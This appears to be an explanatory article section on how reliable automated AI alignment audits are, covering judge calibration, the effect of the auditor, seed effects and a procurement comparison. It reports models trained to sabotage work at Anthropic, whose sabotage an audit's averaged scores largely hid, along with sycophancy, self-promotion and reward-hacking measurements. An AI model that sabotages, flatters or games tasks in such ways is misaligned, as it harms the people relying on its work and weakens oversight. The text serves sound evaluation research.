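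Small human checks are common in this field. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges on ten audits each, and presents this as a way to catch large miscalibration, not to measure the error rate precisely. Even if a judge agreed with the human on all ten audits, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans do the labelling. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that, on the same 1,600 summaries, six judges' scores had correlations of 0.13 to 0.55 with experts' ratings but only 0.02 to 0.05 with crowdworkers' ratings. Bloom's human scores came from the team that developed the judge, whose members may have shared an interpretation of the rubric that other people would not share.

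### Models with known behaviour

Researchers can also test an audit on models whose behaviour they have changed. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattering users or becoming steadily more peppy. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered baseline, and repeated the experiment three times. Neither the model staging the conversation nor the judge had access to the prompt that caused the quirk.

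Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This directly tests whether the scores put models in the right order, because the researchers knew which model should score higher. It covers only large differences, since each altered model had explicit instructions to misbehave. It also provides little evidence that the absolute scores are accurate. A judge that mistook ordinary friendliness for an unhealthy emotional bond would raise both models' rates and might still tell the models apart. Bloom's automatic summary of the emotional-bond test reported concerning engagement in 40% of conversations with the unaltered model, and Bloom's success in separating the two models does not show whether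 that figure is right.

In a harder test, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. A researcher who did not know which was which correctly identified all five within two hours, with the help of Anthropic's internal version of Petri.

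The average scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur. The judge almost always flagged the individual transcripts that contained sabotage, but averaging hid them, so the other two saboteurs did not score clearly higher than the benign models. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.08, which is easy to miss when the other models also misbehave occasionally. The researcher found these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

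The result also depended on the baseline. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the production version of Sonnet 4.5, but so would the two benign models, because their extra training had made them more erratic. A score above the baseline's can therefore show that a model behaves worse, but not that it is a saboteur.

### The same judge, different conversations

When one judge scores two targets on the same questions, its offset cancels in the difference between their scores. If the auditor has a different conversation with each target, that difference also includes any difference in how hard the auditor pushed them.

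Suppose two targets each give in to 20% of an auditor's attempts to persuade them, and the judge correctly records misbehaviour whenever a target gives in at least once. If the auditor makes two independent attempts per audit with the first target and six with the second, the judge will record misbehaviour in 36% of the first target's audits and 74% of the second's. The comparison wrongly suggests that the second target is easier to persuade, even though every verdict is correct.

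Gupta and colleagues measured how much the staging model can affect scores. They took 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, had four models stage them, and used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge throughout. For the quirk of increasing pep, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than its baseline with most staging models, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. The scenarios and the judge were the same, so the gap shrank because of how GPT-5 conducted the conversations.

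Bloom also tested whether rankings stay the same when the settings change. It ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour an option linked to itself, in the same order as Anthropic's own assessment. The scores themselves were not comparable, because Anthropic measured the change in a model's preference and Bloom measured the share of biased choices.

Gupta and colleagues then varied three settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. The last column shows the average rank correlation between pairs of settings, calculated from W.

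| What changed | Kendall's W | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts (0 to 4) | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length (1, 2, 5 or 10 turns) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the evaluating model (four levels) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the ranking as mostly robust to the first two changes. But Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias in nearly every configuration, which is enough to produce a high W. If one of four models always came last, W could not fall below 0.6, and it would average about 0.7 if the other three were in random order. The high values therefore support the finding about Sonnet 4.5 but are not evidence of a stable order among the others. The value of 0.38 implies that Sonnet 4.5 was not alone in last place at every level of reasoning effort, although Gupta and colleagues say it remained the least biased.

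Slater and colleagues found similar sensitivity in Petri. Two auditors tested two targets on coding tasks, and the same three judges scored all the transcripts. Some auditors also received either a real codebase, to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. The table shows sycophancy scores, each averaged over 20 audits.

| Auditor | Extra material | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek minus Grok |
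|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 5.70 | 3.35 | +2.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codebase | 4.10 | 5.00 | −0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts | 7.08 | 4.67 | +2.41 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 7.40 | 2.35 | +5.05 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codebase | 6.50 | 2.80 | +3.70 |
| Grok 4.5 | Transcripts | 7.62 | 2.40 | +5.22 |

DeepSeek looked more sycophantic than Grok in five of the six conditions. Grok scored higher in the sixth, but that could be chance, because the two scores' margins of error overlap. The gap between the models also changed because the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score and raised Grok's, both by more than chance would easily explain.

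Score levels moved even more. Reward hacking here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task, and Grok's average score for it ranged from 1.32 to 9.07 when Grok was both auditor and target. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, a short description of what to look for, produced most of the increase seen with benchmark transcripts. The conversations were different, and the target may really have behaved differently in them, so these shifts need not be judging errors.

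Using the same seeds for every target removes some of this variation. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it on the same 1,500 seeds and compared the scores seed by seed. The fine-tuned versions averaged 2.91 to 3.04, compared with 2.82 for the original. But the seeds covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be correlated, so the 1,500 differences provide less information than 1,500 independent ones. Conversations that start from the same seed also diverge once the targets reply differently.

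Bloom can avoid that problem by sending every target the same single message. This makes the comparison cleaner, but Bloom then cannot measure behaviour that appears only after several turns.

### Validating an audit without labels

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for safety audits in languages or fields without a labelled benchmark. The scores should separate models known to differ in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and stay stable when the audit is repeated. They applied the checks to their own tool, SimpleAudit, which rates conversations on a five-step scale and converts the average to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

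To test the scores on a known difference, they compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, from which developers had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each comparison used ten runs per version on eight Norwegian scenarios. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run of the safe model scores higher than one of the unsafe model, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every combination of target size and the two larger local auditors and judges. Like the test with Bloom's altered models, this validates the order of the scores when the difference is large and known. It does not test failures unrelated to refusal, or whether the scores are too high or too low.

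Next, they varied the target, auditor and judge and calculated partial η² for each. This is the variation in scores due to one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures need not add up to one because each has a different denominator. If the factors' effects did not overlap, they would account for about 38%, 14% and 12% of the total variation, with 36% unexplained. The target had the largest effect, but a different auditor or judge could still change a score considerably.

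Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when models are compared, while the auditor's does not. Their evidence on judges is indirect, because they did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement was a constant offset, which is the part that would cancel. The two larger local judges often differed from GPT-5 by one step on the scale, but dismissed only about 10% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as severe, compared with 44% for the smallest judge.

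The auditor's effect was clearer. When GPT-5 was the auditor, all the safe models scored lower and the differences between them almost disappeared. An auditor can therefore be good at finding failures but still not separate the targets well enough to rank them.

The average of nine runs was typically within 0.9 points of the average of all ten, compared with 8.3 points for a single run. The 0.9 figure understates the uncertainty because the nine runs are part of the ten. If single runs vary as much as the 8.3-point figure suggests, the average of ten will still typically be almost three points from the average over unlimited runs.

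Validating one Petri dimension does not show that the other 37 are reliable, because the same checks gave different results for different dimensions. Scores for "concerning" behaviour passed all three checks, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 throughout. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the target but did not reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones. For "admirable" behaviour, the judge affected scores at least as much as the target did (0.26 against 0.20).

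### A procurement comparison

Gautam and colleagues then used SimpleAudit to compare two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. They ran 36 scenarios ten times for each model, with Qwen3.5 122B as both auditor and judge. Besides the average score, they reported the critical rate, the share of conversations given the most severe rating. The table shows Borealis minus Gemma in percentage points, so a positive score difference or a negative critical-rate difference favours Borealis.

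| Model size (parameters) | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language scenarios | Critical rate, language scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis did better overall at every size, though the difference at 1 billion parameters was within the variation between runs. On the language scenarios at 27 billion, Borealis had the higher average but Gemma had fewer critical failures, so an agency has to decide in advance which measure of risk matters more.

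That conflict is based on very little data. The reported rates imply 80 language conversations per model, so 3.8 points is a difference of three conversations. The overall lead of 6.0 points is more certain, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points, estimated from the variation between runs.

The better model averaged only 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations received the most severe rating. Both figures depend on the scenarios, auditor and judge, so an agency with a minimum safety standard would still need local experts to review the scenarios and grade a sample of the transcripts.
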